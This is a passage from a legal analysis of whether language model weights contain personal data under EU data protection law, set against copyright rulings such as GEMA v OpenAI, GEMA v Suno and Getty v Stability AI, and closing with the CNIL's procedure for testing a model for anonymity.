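Hamburg's argument from tokens is the weakest part of its case. A medical file is personal data even though no single letter in it is information about anyone, so the fact that a token such as "ller" is not information about anyone does not show that a model holds no personal data. Nolte and colleagues make this point with image, audio and PDF files, which are personal data if they identify someone, although nobody can read the underlying numbers directly. David Rosenthal, a Swiss lawyer, makes it with a scanned CV in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), published by his law firm, VISCHER. The image file contains only pixel values, and software has to turn them into a picture before anyone can read the CV.

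Rosenthal also objects that Hamburg looked at only one part of the model. The discussion paper describes tokens and embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model), but a model also has many layers that combine information from across a passage. Although the syllable that tends to follow "Mü" is a fact about German, a model that correctly gives Donald Trump's date of birth has learned something about him.

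Denmark's comparison of a model to a statistical report has a similar weakness. Nolte and colleagues reply that a model, unlike a report, will output information about a person when prompted with that person's name. A report is also anonymous only when its authors have aggregated the data until no individual remains visible, and a report with a table row describing one identifiable patient would not be anonymous. The comparison assumes that training always aggregates data to that degree, but this is the point in dispute, and the extraction experiments suggest that training doesn't.

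Nolte and colleagues also used an editing method called MEMIT to change the weights of GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model. Before the edit, the model completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". Afterwards it answered "Macron", while an unrelated answer about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. This counts against Hamburg's claim that nobody can make targeted changes to a model's parameters without risking its overall function. The edit only partly worked, because the model still answered "Trump" when the question was worded differently. A president's name is also among the most frequently repeated facts in training data, so the experiment is evidence that weights can hold a fact about a named person, but only weak evidence about private individuals.

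*LLMs Are Not Databases*, published by the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, makes the fullest case on the other side. It argues that a false analogy misleads regulators. A database holds entries that someone can look up, whereas a model holds probabilities that it uses to construct new text. Verbatim memorisation is rare and mostly affects text repeated many times. A model that calls John Doe a lawyer in Chicago may simply have combined a common name, a common profession and a large city. If regulators treated every such statement as a leak of stored data, developers would have to suppress useful abilities to prevent harms that often have nothing to do with the training data.

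ICLE is right that an output about a person does not prove that the weights contained that information. But it defines memorisation as occurring in outputs and expressly sets aside whether the weights contain personal data. Its legal argument mostly concerns US statutes, which generally impose liability for disclosing or misusing information. The GDPR also regulates storing personal data in any format, so it can apply to a model that does not resemble a database.

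ICLE also supports its claim that memorisation is rare with a rate of about 0.1%, which is a minimum. It calculates this rate from the 2021 experiment on GPT-2 by Carlini and colleagues, who generated more than 600,000 texts and confirmed 604 cases of memorisation. They checked only 1,800 of those texts, chosen as the most likely candidates. ICLE itself lists addresses, phone numbers and standard contact lines among the text that models reproduce most readily.

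### Whether a simple question is enough

If the form of storage doesn't matter, the dispute is about how easily someone can extract personal data. Hamburg mainly considered attacks by experts. Rosenthal replies that people usually just ask the model. He queried OpenAI's GPT-4o through its API, without ChatGPT, and it reliably gave Trump's date of birth.

On this account, the prompt works like a key. HmbBfDI had rejected the comparison with encryption, arguing that no key restores all of the training data. That is correct, but a complainant needs only a prompt that brings up their own details.

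Telling a retained detail from an invented one is harder, and VISCHER proposes a practical test. The tester rewords the question and varies the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. If the answer stays the same, the weights probably hold it. Rosenthal tried this with the birthday of Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. GPT-4o always gave October 1987, but the day changed from the 9th to the 14th to the 3rd as he raised the temperature. He concluded that the model had retained the month and year but not the day. When he asked about "Maximilian Schrems" instead, the model gave the 11th with fairly high probability, so it may have retained a full date under the longer name.

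This is a sensible first check, but it can give both false positives and false negatives. A model may consistently guess an email address from a person's name, and it may fail to produce a detail it has retained, as Zhang and Mireshghallah found with the Enron addresses.

Rosenthal calls the question of whether a model holds personal data "basically the wrong one", because data protection duties fall on people and organisations for what they do, not on objects. He thinks the answer depends on whether the people using a particular model are reasonably likely to enter prompts that bring up personal data, so it can differ between users. A company that uses a model only to summarise its own documents may have no reason to enter such prompts. He concludes that in many and perhaps most applications the model contains no personal data in the legal sense.

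Rosenthal's position is more careful than Hamburg's but considerably more lenient than the EDPB's, which came five months later. He disregards methods of reading information directly from the weights because ordinary users don't use them, whereas the EDPB counts them. He would also make the complainant or the authority show that the disputed information is in the model. He suggests that the provider of a public chatbot has to expect questions about public figures but can assume that users won't ask about anyone else until there is evidence that they do. That assumption seems unrealistic, because people search for their neighbours, tenants and job applicants online, and there is little reason to think they would never use a chatbot for it.

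Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen, goes further than Rosenthal. Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, accepts that a model may be anonymous even if someone could extract personal data from it, as long as identification is not reasonably likely. But she considers it highly likely or even certain that some people will be identified from publicly available general-purpose models, because privacy researchers constantly try to extract personal data from these models and succeed. Hamburg had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that the effort must be disproportionate if only researchers make it. The wording of Recital 26 favours Pesch, because it covers means that "another person" is reasonably likely to use and makes no exception for researchers.

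The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a test for anonymised data that falls between these views. As VISCHER describes it, the ICO asks whether a "motivated intruder" with average skills and no prior knowledge could identify people by legal means. Like Hamburg, the ICO leaves out criminal methods and specialist expertise, at least as a starting point, but it assumes the intruder will make an effort to get the data. The test covers anonymisation in general and does not settle whether weights hold personal data. Applied to a model, it would probably treat as personal data any detail that someone could obtain by typing in a name and asking a few questions.

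### California's statute

California addressed the question through legislation. Its main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, gives people rights to access, correct and delete the personal information that businesses hold about them. AB 1008 amended the act's definition of personal information. The bill became law on 28 September 2024 (CalMatters, *AB 1008*, 2024) and took effect on 1 January 2025 (EPIC, *California Legislative Session Roundup*).

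Under the amendment, personal information can exist in physical formats, such as paper documents and vinyl records, and in digital formats, such as text and video files. It can also exist in "abstract digital formats", which include compressed or encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". This is close to the EDPB's view that encoding is irrelevant, and it contradicts the idea that information stops being personal when it becomes abstract.

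Staff at the state's privacy agency recommended that it support the bill as a "helpful reiteration of existing law", under which businesses already had to respond to requests about personal information in AI systems (Mahoney, 2024, *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*). CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, and its partners disagreed and jointly requested a veto, calling the clause on AI systems "inaccurate and misleading" and complaining that the bill did not define such systems.

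California's AB 1008 does not fully settle whether model weights can contain personal information. Francis and colleagues report that an earlier draft said personal information could exist in "the model weights of artificial neural networks". The final text refers only to AI systems, and a system's search tools or other parts may supply the information instead of the model. ICLE can therefore still say that California law does not expressly treat weights as personal information, although it should have discussed AB 1008 before saying so.

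The legislature's analysis also suggested that a business could comply with a deletion request by changing the parameters, fine-tuning the model, removing the person from the training data or filtering the system's inputs and outputs. If a filter is enough, a Californian whose details are in the weights may get much the same remedy as someone in Hamburg, where the authority denied that the weights held any personal data. Francis and colleagues note that California's attorney general and privacy agency will have to decide what the law requires.

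California's definition also excludes "publicly available information", a limit that European law does not have. Mahoney notes that the amendment left this exclusion unchanged in substance. Developers take most of their training data from public websites, so the exclusion may cover much of what a model retains about people.

### Germany after the EDPB's opinion

The German federal commissioner (BfDI) held a public consultation on personal data in AI models from 10 July to 31 August 2025. It started from the premise that developers usually can't anonymise a model completely and reliably because they use so much data. *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), a response from the digital policy association D64, warns that strict anonymisation could deprive language models of their central function, representing and connecting knowledge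 about the real world. This is a serious objection to requiring anonymity, but it also implies that useful models contain knowledge about people, which is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's position.

Two of the commissioner's officials presented the results in January 2026. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, evaluated 30 responses, more than half of them from business. On whether a language model can be anonymous, they divided the answers as follows:

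| View | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Always anonymous | One sixth |
| Never anonymous | One sixth |
| Depends on the context and the risk | Two thirds |

The officials noted that the first view contradicts the EDPB's opinion. Respondents also disagreed about the facts. In 37% of the answers on extraction, respondents rated the risk that someone could extract personal data as real or high, and in 27% they rated it as low. In another 9%, they said that extracted data are not personal because the model has newly generated them.

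These figures describe the opinions of organisations that chose to respond, so they are not evidence of what weights contain. The officials' explanation is a better guide to the federal authority's position. Bortnikov and Gosten say personal data can be extracted from large language models. They also say the link to individuals exists inside the model in abstract form, whereas Hamburg had argued that abstraction removes this link.

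The Hamburg authority may no longer hold its original view. Pesch reports, citing two independent, unnamed sources, that the authority expressly abandoned it at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's use of personal data to train AI. This second-hand account should not be treated as a formal withdrawal. The authority had presented its paper as reflecting its "current state of knowledge", so a change of mind after the EDPB's opinion would not be surprising. Until the change is confirmed, a developer would be unwise to rely on the 2024 paper or to assume that the authority has replaced it with the EDPB's test.

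The Cologne case did not produce a judicial answer either. A consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court for an urgent order to stop Meta from training on its users' public posts, and the court refused on 23 May 2025. A judgment about whether Meta could start training does not establish what its weights would contain afterwards. Pesch criticises the court for not addressing the trained model or its uses, and suspects that the judges did not realise Meta was training a general-purpose model. The Court of Justice had not ruled on whether weights hold personal data when HmbBfDI published its paper.

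## Identifiable by whom: why the same weights can be judged differently

Rosenthal's view that a model can hold personal data for one user and not for another belongs to an older dispute about identifiability. Under the "objective" approach, information is personal for everyone who holds it if anyone could link it to a person. Under the "relative" approach, whether it is personal depends on the means available to the holder. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has moved towards the relative approach in two judgments, neither of which concerned AI. If the same reasoning applies to weights, two companies can hold identical copies of a model while only one of them has duties under the GDPR.

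### *Breyer*: an IP address without a name

Most German federal websites used to log each visitor's IP address, along with the page requested, any search terms and the time, to repel attacks and prosecute the attackers. Patrick Breyer, who had used several of these sites, sued to stop them from keeping his address after each visit. The address was dynamic, meaning it changed with every new connection, and only his internet provider could tell which customer had been using it. A German appeal court decided that the logs were personal data only if Breyer had revealed his identity during the visit, for instance through an email address containing his name. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the CJEU whether it mattered that the provider could identify him when the websites could not.

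In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the CJEU ruled that a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. No single party needs to hold all the information. German law did not let the provider give Breyer's name directly to the website operators, but after a cyberattack they could apparently ask the authorities to obtain it. The Court considered this sufficient, provided that the German court confirmed that this option existed.

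The test is relative, because the Court asked what this particular operator could do. But it sets a low bar, since it covered websites that had no reason to identify most of their visitors and would have needed an attack, an official request and a third party's records to identify any of them.

### *EDPS v SRB*: comments without their authors

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body, put the Spanish bank Banco Popular into resolution, a procedure for failing banks. It later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. They registered with proof of identity before submitting comments, and each comment received a random 33-character code. Stalla-Bourdillon explains in *Between Nuance and Caution* (2025) that the SRB sent comments to the auditing firm Deloitte with their codes but without the registration data, so Deloitte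 couldn't look up who had written them. Such data are pseudonymised, which means they can be attributed to a person only with additional information that is kept separately.

Several of the people affected complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed. The EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision, and the EDPS appealed.

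The CJEU set aside the General Court's judgment on 4 September 2025 but accepted an important part of its reasoning. According to the CJEU's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". A recipient such as Deloitte can, in Stalla-Bourdillon's analysis, treat the data as anonymous only if it can neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify people in other ways, such as by cross-checking the comments against other data.

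None of this relieved the SRB of its duty to inform people. The CJEU held that this duty arises when an organisation collects the data, so what mattered was whether the SRB could identify the commenters, which it could. The CJEU sent the case back to the General Court without a final finding on whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte.

Both judgments interpreted other EU data protection laws, but their definitions of personal data are essentially the same as the GDPR's.

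### One model in four hands

Deloitte could read every comment in its file but didn't know who had written it, whereas someone with a model often knows a person's name but not what the weights hold about that person. Once the model has given the person's correct phone number, no further identification is needed. Holders of a model therefore differ mainly in how easily they can extract the information. Neither judgment dealt with this situation, but it seems reasonable to count the ability to extract information as one of the "means" in the legal test, as both Rosenthal and the EDPB do.

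Suppose a model has retained Anna Kowalska's phone number from her old business website, and four parties use the model in different ways.

| Party | How it could obtain the number | Duties if the number is personal data in its hands |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with the training data | Prompt the model with the exact text that preceded the number, then check the answer against the original page | A lawful basis for training and for storing the weights, security, and responses to requests for access, correction and erasure |
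| Company that has downloaded the weights | Query the model without filters or limits, read the token probabilities, or train the model further | A lawful basis for storing its copy, security, and responses to requests about that copy |
| Business using a hosted interface | Send prompts through the developer's filters | None for weights it does not hold, but it is responsible for personal data in its prompts and in the answers it uses |
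| Ordinary user | Ask the chatbot | Usually none, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities |

The company with the downloaded weights can do much of what the developer can, even without the training files. If Anna's old page is still online, the company can use the same prefix as the developer. It can also train the model further, which brought out more addresses in Zhang and Mireshghallah's Enron experiment. It can't check the answer against the training files, but it can call the number to check it.

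It is harder to say whether a company that could extract the number, but doesn't want to, holds personal data. Rosenthal, writing for VISCHER, thinks it usually doesn't. He compares the company to someone who has a name somewhere in a huge, disorganised pile of documents and will search the pile only if the name is worth the trouble. *Breyer* suggests otherwise, since the Court did not ask whether the websites had any interest in identifying Breyer. The comparison also fits poorly when the model gives Anna's number in reply to a simple question, because finding it then takes only a few seconds.

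Even on Rosenthal's view, the company could go from having no personal data about Anna to having some once she complains. Her request gives the company her name and probably the number as well, which is all it needs to write a suitable prompt.

The hosted interface separates responsibilities more clearly. Rosenthal argues that each business using a shared hosted model is responsible for its own use, but not for the others' use. The host is responsible for storing the model, if the weights are personal data in its hands at all. Anna would therefore have to take a complaint about the weights to the host or the developer, even if she found her number through a different company's chatbot.

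### Systems built on a model that is not anonymous

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has reached a similar result for whole systems. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) follows the EDPB's test for models. But a company can build a model that fails the test into a system with safeguards that make the likelihood of extraction insignificant. Using the system may then fall outside the GDPR, even though the GDPR still covers the model.

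The CNIL attaches demanding conditions to this:

- No user, however malicious, may be able to reach or recover the model itself by any means reasonably likely to be used.
- The provider must always test the system by attacking it, whereas the CNIL requires such tests for a model alone only in most cases.
- As in the EDPB's test, people with unauthorised access count too.
- Contract terms that forbid extraction can support technical safeguards but can't replace them.

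The CNIL also recommends that the provider give its customers enough documentation to verify the claim. Otherwise, customers would have to take the provider's word that they were not processing personal data from the model.

A hospital might buy a tool that accepts only doctors' notes and returns only the same notes in a standard layout. Its staff may then have no realistic way of obtaining Anna's number from the model inside the tool. If so, the hospital would have no duties concerning what the weights retain about her, although it would still have to protect its patients' data.

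Filtering the outputs leaves the number in the weights, so one could object that whoever stores them is still processing Anna's data. The CNIL does not deny this. It exempts only the use of the system from data protection law. The provider of a non-anonymous model keeps its own obligations, including when it supplies the model to a company that intends to build such a system. This is consistent with the EDPB's position that a filter can't make the underlying model anonymous, and it resembles the reasoning in *SRB*, where the same comments could be personal data for the SRB and not for Deloitte.

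The objection is stronger as a practical point. The number stays on a server, and a single flaw in the safeguards could expose it, as Ahmed and colleagues showed with books. The CNIL tells providers to recheck their analysis regularly as extraction techniques improve. If someone extracts personal data, the provider must consider whether this is a data breach and notify the CNIL within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk. The provider is not necessarily at fault if it had tested the system properly and nobody could have foreseen the new technique.

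The CNIL's approach is therefore convincing for narrow tools such as the hospital's. A general-purpose chatbot seems much less likely to qualify, because its users can ask about anyone and its developer wants it to answer most questions.

### Openly released weights

A developer that publishes its weights can't use the CNIL's route for the published file, because the safeguards are not part of that file.

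*SRB* makes the developer's position harder still. As Stalla-Bourdillon recounts, the CJEU also considered transfers of pseudonymised data. Unless it can be ruled out that the recipients have reasonable means of identifying someone, that person counts as identifiable both for the transfer and for the recipients' later use of the data. Rosenthal had already drawn a similar conclusion from an earlier judgment on vehicle identification numbers. On his account, someone who has a model file and doesn't know how to run it holds no personal data, but may still come under data protection law by giving the file to someone who does.

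Anyone with an internet connection can download openly released weights, including researchers who specialise in extracting training data. It is very difficult to rule out that one of them could recover a detail the weights have retained. Stalla-Bourdillon criticises the Court for considering only the recipients an organisation expects, and argues that data released to many people need a different risk assessment from data sent to one. Anyone assessing published weights would have to assume a capable attacker with unlimited attempts.

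A licence that prohibits extraction would probably not change the result. *Breyer* excludes identification that the law prohibits, but a licence is only a contract, and the CNIL treats contracts as a supplement to technical measures. Publication is also practically irreversible. If someone discovers a new extraction method, a developer can add a filter to a model it hosts, but not to copies on other people's computers.

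A developer that wants to publish its weights must therefore either show that they are anonymous even against expert attacks or find a lawful basis for disclosing the personal data in them to the public. This gives companies a reason to keep their models closed, even when an open model would retain no more personal data than a closed one. Keeping models closed would hinder research into memorisation, among other things, because many of the experiments that measured how much weights retain depended on open models.

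### The Digital Omnibus

In its November 2025 Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed a change to the definition of personal data that would have written a relative approach into the GDPR.

The change reads like a summary of *SRB*, but the EDPB and the EDPS opposed it in a joint opinion in February 2026. White quotes the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The concern is justified. In *SRB*, the relevant perspective depended on the circumstances, and passing data to a recipient better able to identify people could bring the data back under data protection law. A definition that considered only the holder's own means of identification could remove this rule about recipients, which matters most for openly released weights.

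The member states' governments, which also rejected the new definition, turned to pseudonymisation. Under a draft of 3 September, reported by Tar in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026), pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual. Developers might try to apply such a rule to weights, since Rosenthal describes the personal data in a model as pseudonymised, with the prompt as the key. But pseudonymisation works only if the people who hold the data don't have the key, and anyone can supply this key by typing a name into a chatbot.

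The Commission's other changes concern training, and Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, examines the two main ones. A new Article 88c would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, subject to safeguards. A new exemption in Article 9 would cover sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, which current law does not allow developers to process on the basis of a legitimate interest alone. Developers relying on the exemption would have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data, remove or protect any they found, and take measures against memorisation.

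Hacker supports an exemption for sensitive data, because large training sets typically contain some and most commercial training in the EU would otherwise be nearly impossible. But he considers the Commission's wording far too broad. It covers operating AI systems as well as training models, so a company could be allowed to analyse patients' health data simply because it used AI instead of ordinary software. He would limit the exemption to what is strictly necessary for developing and modifying models, and require state-of-the-art measures against memorisation, since preventing it completely may not be possible.

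The Council has gone back and forth on Article 88c. The EDPB and the EDPS supported it on condition that legislators added safeguards, but in April 2026 the governments opposed it, according to Agence Europe (2026). The September draft reinstated it. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the October position includes a new article that allows companies to develop and operate AI models on the basis of a legitimate interest, without consent. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that people would keep their right to object, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position. In *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* (2026), Schrems's organisation, noyb, said the result creates "massive loopholes for AI".

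As of December 2026, none of these changes to the GDPR is law. A separate part of the package, which postponed deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR part, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027.

If the Council's version of the AI article is adopted, a company that stores a non-anonymous model will find it easier to show a lawful basis for storing it. But the weights would still hold personal data, so Anna could ask the company for access to her data, or ask it to correct or erase them.

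## How copyright courts have answered the same question

Data protection authorities have mostly discussed the contents of weights in general terms. Copyright courts have had to rule on particular models and particular works, because a copyright owner can object to an unauthorised copy even if nobody looks at it. Two courts reached opposite results a week apart in November 2025. The High Court of England and Wales found that an image generator stored none of Getty Images' photographs. The Munich Regional Court then found that two OpenAI models contained the lyrics of German songs. The judges disagreed less than this suggests, because Getty had conceded that the generator did not store its photographs, while the German claimant set out to prove that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics.

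### Song lyrics in GPT-4 and GPT-4o

GEMA, which manages music rights for German songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on all nine.

GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a given song were, and then asked for the chorus or a verse. ChatGPT answered without searching the web. Some tests used custom versions of ChatGPT with web search switched off. The lawyers' instructions described these versions as experts that could recite any lyrics in full, which may have made the model more likely to answer, but the instructions contained none of the lyrics.

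The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) compared the models' answers with the original lyrics and concluded that the models had memorised them, in a 2025 judgment that Bavaria's legal database lists as *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*. According to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the court ruled out coincidence because the matching texts were too long and complex.

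The court had to decide whether this was "reproduction", which German and EU law reserve to the copyright owner. The EU directive covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". The court held that the weights contain the lyrics in a physical form, and that the lyrics need only be perceptible indirectly, here by prompting the model. GEMA did not have to identify a separate record of each song, and it did not matter that training had broken the lyrics up into parameters. Hamburg's data protection authority had relied on similar features of language models to argue that they store no personal data.

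LG München I issued two bans, one on reproducing the lyrics in the models and one on reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. Each violation can cost OpenAI up to €250,000. An output filter could satisfy the second ban but not the first. The court allowed GEMA to enforce the bans before the judgment is final if GEMA puts up security. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

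*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, criticises the court for relying on fragments as short as a 25-word chorus. Reproducing 25 words in the right order is good evidence that the weights retain those words, but not that they retain the rest of the song. The post also cites the capacity estimate by Morris and colleagues, but this argument is weaker because a large model has ample room for nine songs.

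### Melodies in a music generator

The same chamber of the Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in a case against Suno, a US company whose model turns short text prompts into songs. LG München I (2026) prohibited Suno from reproducing six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". This time GEMA based its claim only on the music, not the lyrics.

According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, GEMA entered the lyrics, the title and a style, and the model produced a song with the original melody. Suno replied that the lyrics had steered the model. The court accepted that lyrics influence rhythm, since a stressed syllable has to fall on a stressed beat, but the same words can go with different tunes. It concluded that the melody must have come from the model.

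Suno also argued that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA had claimed only that the weights held six works, and that models are more likely to retain works that appear often in training. The court also considered it irrelevant that the model had discarded detail, and compared the weights to an MP3 file, which keeps only the parts of a recording that people can hear.

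The evidence was weaker than in the OpenAI case in one respect, because GEMA had entered identical prompts between 4 and 176 times. The court held that one match per song was enough, since repeating a prompt does not change the model's weights or output probabilities and so does not steer it. This is correct, but more attempts also make a chance match more likely, and one match in 176 attempts is a rate of only about 0.6%. An expert could have estimated how often a model not trained on the song would produce something similar. The court refused to appoint one because Suno had neither engaged with the research on memorisation nor offered another explanation, so the finding depends partly on how Suno defended itself.

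GEMA lost a different claim because of the 176 attempts. The court found that Suno had not made the songs available on demand, because users who may need that many attempts can't get a song whenever they choose. But in its view, a work can be in the weights even if users can't reliably extract it. The judgment was not final when Conventus Law reported it, and an appeal seemed likely.

### Getty's photographs

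Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, alleging that it had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's pictures without permission. Getty dropped its claims about training and outputs shortly before closing submissions because it had found no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images.

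The main remaining copyright claim concerned importing and distributing the model. UK law prohibits knowingly importing an "infringing copy" for business purposes. The term includes an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights met this definition because Stability had copied Getty's photographs while producing them. According to the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty did not claim that the model was a copy of the photographs or that it stored any.

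Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument. She accepted that exposure to Getty's pictures had altered the weights, but found that "they do not store an infringing copy" and are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025). To be an infringing copy, the model itself had to be a copy, and it was not enough that Stability had made copies while making it.

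The judge's description of the weights sounds like Hamburg's when read out of context, but she did not have to decide whether a few photographs had survived in them. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that both sides had agreed that the weights stored no visual information from the training data.

The expert evidence would not have settled that either, because it did not rule out the weights storing a few images. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes an expert who compared the size of the weights with a training dataset of about 220 terabytes and concluded that the weights could not store all the images. The same argument later failed for Suno.

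The Getty watermarks in some of Stable Diffusion's output suggest that repetition mattered here too. Getty complained about these watermarks, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* reports that Getty had "very limited success" with its trade mark claims. Every picture on Getty's websites displays a watermark, so the training data probably contained the same few marks many times. The model's ability to reproduce them does not show that it retained any of the photographs underneath.

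In 2026 Getty asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable after all. The appeal has limits, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. The claims about training and outputs were no longer before the High Court when it gave judgment, and Getty's concession about storage makes the case a poor test of whether a model that has demonstrably memorised a work contains a copy of it.

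### Why the results differ

The courts differed mostly because they had different evidence, and neither examined individual weights. The Munich court concluded that the weights contained the original works because the model's outputs closely matched them. The High Court had an agreed statement that the weights contained no copies of the originals.

The statutes matter less, since an English court could presumably reach the Munich result if a claimant proved that a model stored a work. UK law treats storing a work "in any medium by electronic means" as copying. The statute affected Getty mainly by making the place of training important, which left the company with an indirect claim about imports.

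The kind of model doesn't explain much either. Lyrics are easier to check than photographs because a tester can compare them word for word, but the Munich court also found reproductions in Suno's model, which generates audio and loses detail. The choice of works may have mattered more. GEMA selected a handful of hits that people have quoted or uploaded many times, whereas Getty's original claim covered millions of pictures, most of which are presumably much less common online.

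American scholars disagree about how easy it must be to extract a work from a model before the weights count as a copy. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Grimmelmann and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper (2024) argue that a model has memorised a text if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it by any means, and that such a model is a copy in the copyright sense. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect that courts will probably find a copy only if the work is "straightforward to extract", a result they call unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss, though he had no clients when the article came out. When the Munich court applied US law to Suno's training, it left open whether the weights were reproductions.

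### The case before the EU's highest court

The CJEU could settle the point for the whole EU in *Like Company v Google*, but it probably won't. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, complained that Google's chatbot Gemini displayed text partly identical to an article on its website, according to the CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025). A Hungarian court asked the CJEU about both the model's training and the chatbot's answers.

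Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, recommended on 3 November 2026 that they decline to answer the questions about training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The chatbot can retrieve web pages while it composes an answer, so a close match with an article may show only that it has just retrieved the page. GEMA had avoided this problem by testing without web search.

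Szpunar also discusses the trained model itself, in case the judges disagree with him about the questions on training, but he warns that some of these views are provisional. His opinion does not bind the Court. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the judges were beginning their deliberations and would give judgment later.

### From a copy of a work to information about a person

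The Munich judgments support the EDPB's view that encoding information in weights does not remove it. If a model can retain the words of "Männer", it can also retain a sentence about Anna Kowalska that appears often enough in the training data. The court also looked at particular songs instead of average retention, much as the EDPB wants authorities to consider every person in the training data. But the legal tests in copyright and data protection differ in ways that can change the result.

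| | Copyright | Data protection |
|---|---|---|
| What the weights must hold | A recognisable part of a work's expression | Information relating to an identifiable living person |
| Plain facts | Not protected | Covered if they relate to a person |
| Altered or false content | Covered if the original expression is still recognisable | Covered even if it is false |
| How easily it must come out | Disputed. The Munich court accepted one match in up to 176 attempts. | By means reasonably likely to be used |
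| Who has to supply the evidence | The copyright owner, who must prove the copying | The developer, if it claims that the model is anonymous |

Song lyrics are usually not information about an identifiable person, so a model could hold all nine of GEMA's texts without holding personal data. But GEMA's lawyers also asked the chatbot who had written the lyrics. A correct answer is personal data if the songwriter is alive, although copyright does not protect the fact of who wrote a song.

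News articles show the difference in the other direction. According to the CJEU's summary of the *Like Company* opinion, the publisher's right covers the way an article is written, not the facts it reports. A model that had learned about Anna's bankruptcy from a newspaper could describe it entirely in new words without infringing that right. It would still give out information about her, and she might object to the paraphrase as much as to the original.

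Even where a model has retained personal data word for word, the legal outcome may depend on how hard the data is to extract. If a model gave Anna's phone number only once in 176 answers, the Munich court's reasoning would suggest that the number is in the weights, but an authority would still have to decide whether anyone is reasonably likely to obtain it.

Matches are also harder to interpret when the information is short. A long verse is very unlikely to match by chance, but a model that outputs someone's correct year of birth with a random day will get the full date right about once in 365 attempts. Hamburg had argued that ruling out coincidence requires access to the training data. LG München I recorded as undisputed that researchers can tell whether an output was memorised without that access, by combining several statistical measures. The parties' agreement on this does not show how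 well such methods work on something as short as a birthday.

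## Testing a model for personal data

GEMA won its case by showing that OpenAI's models had retained nine songs it had chosen. A developer that wants authorities to treat its model as anonymous has a harder task, because it must show that nobody can reasonably extract from the model the personal data of anyone in the training data. The CNIL has published a procedure for this (English version dated 5 January 2026). It expects every developer that trained a model on personal data to carry out an analysis, even if the developer is confident the model holds none.

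### What the developer has to document

The CNIL's procedure starts with the developer's file, which should include any data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of a project's risks to people), or the reasons for not making one, and any advice from the company's data protection officer. The file should also describe the measures against re-identification for each source of training data, with web addresses where relevant. Finally, it should list the attackers the developer considered, from the weakest to the strongest, and the risks that remain.

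The CNIL based this list on the EDPB's opinion, which sets out the evidence authorities should look for. The last column of the table gives the main limit of each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What the authority should check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources | Whether the developer avoided unsuitable sources and limited the collection of personal data | A suitable source can still contain someone's address |
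| Data preparation | Whether the developer considered anonymous or pseudonymised data, and filtered out irrelevant personal data | Filters miss some details |
| Training method | Steps against overfitting, and privacy techniques such as differential privacy | The protection depends on the settings |
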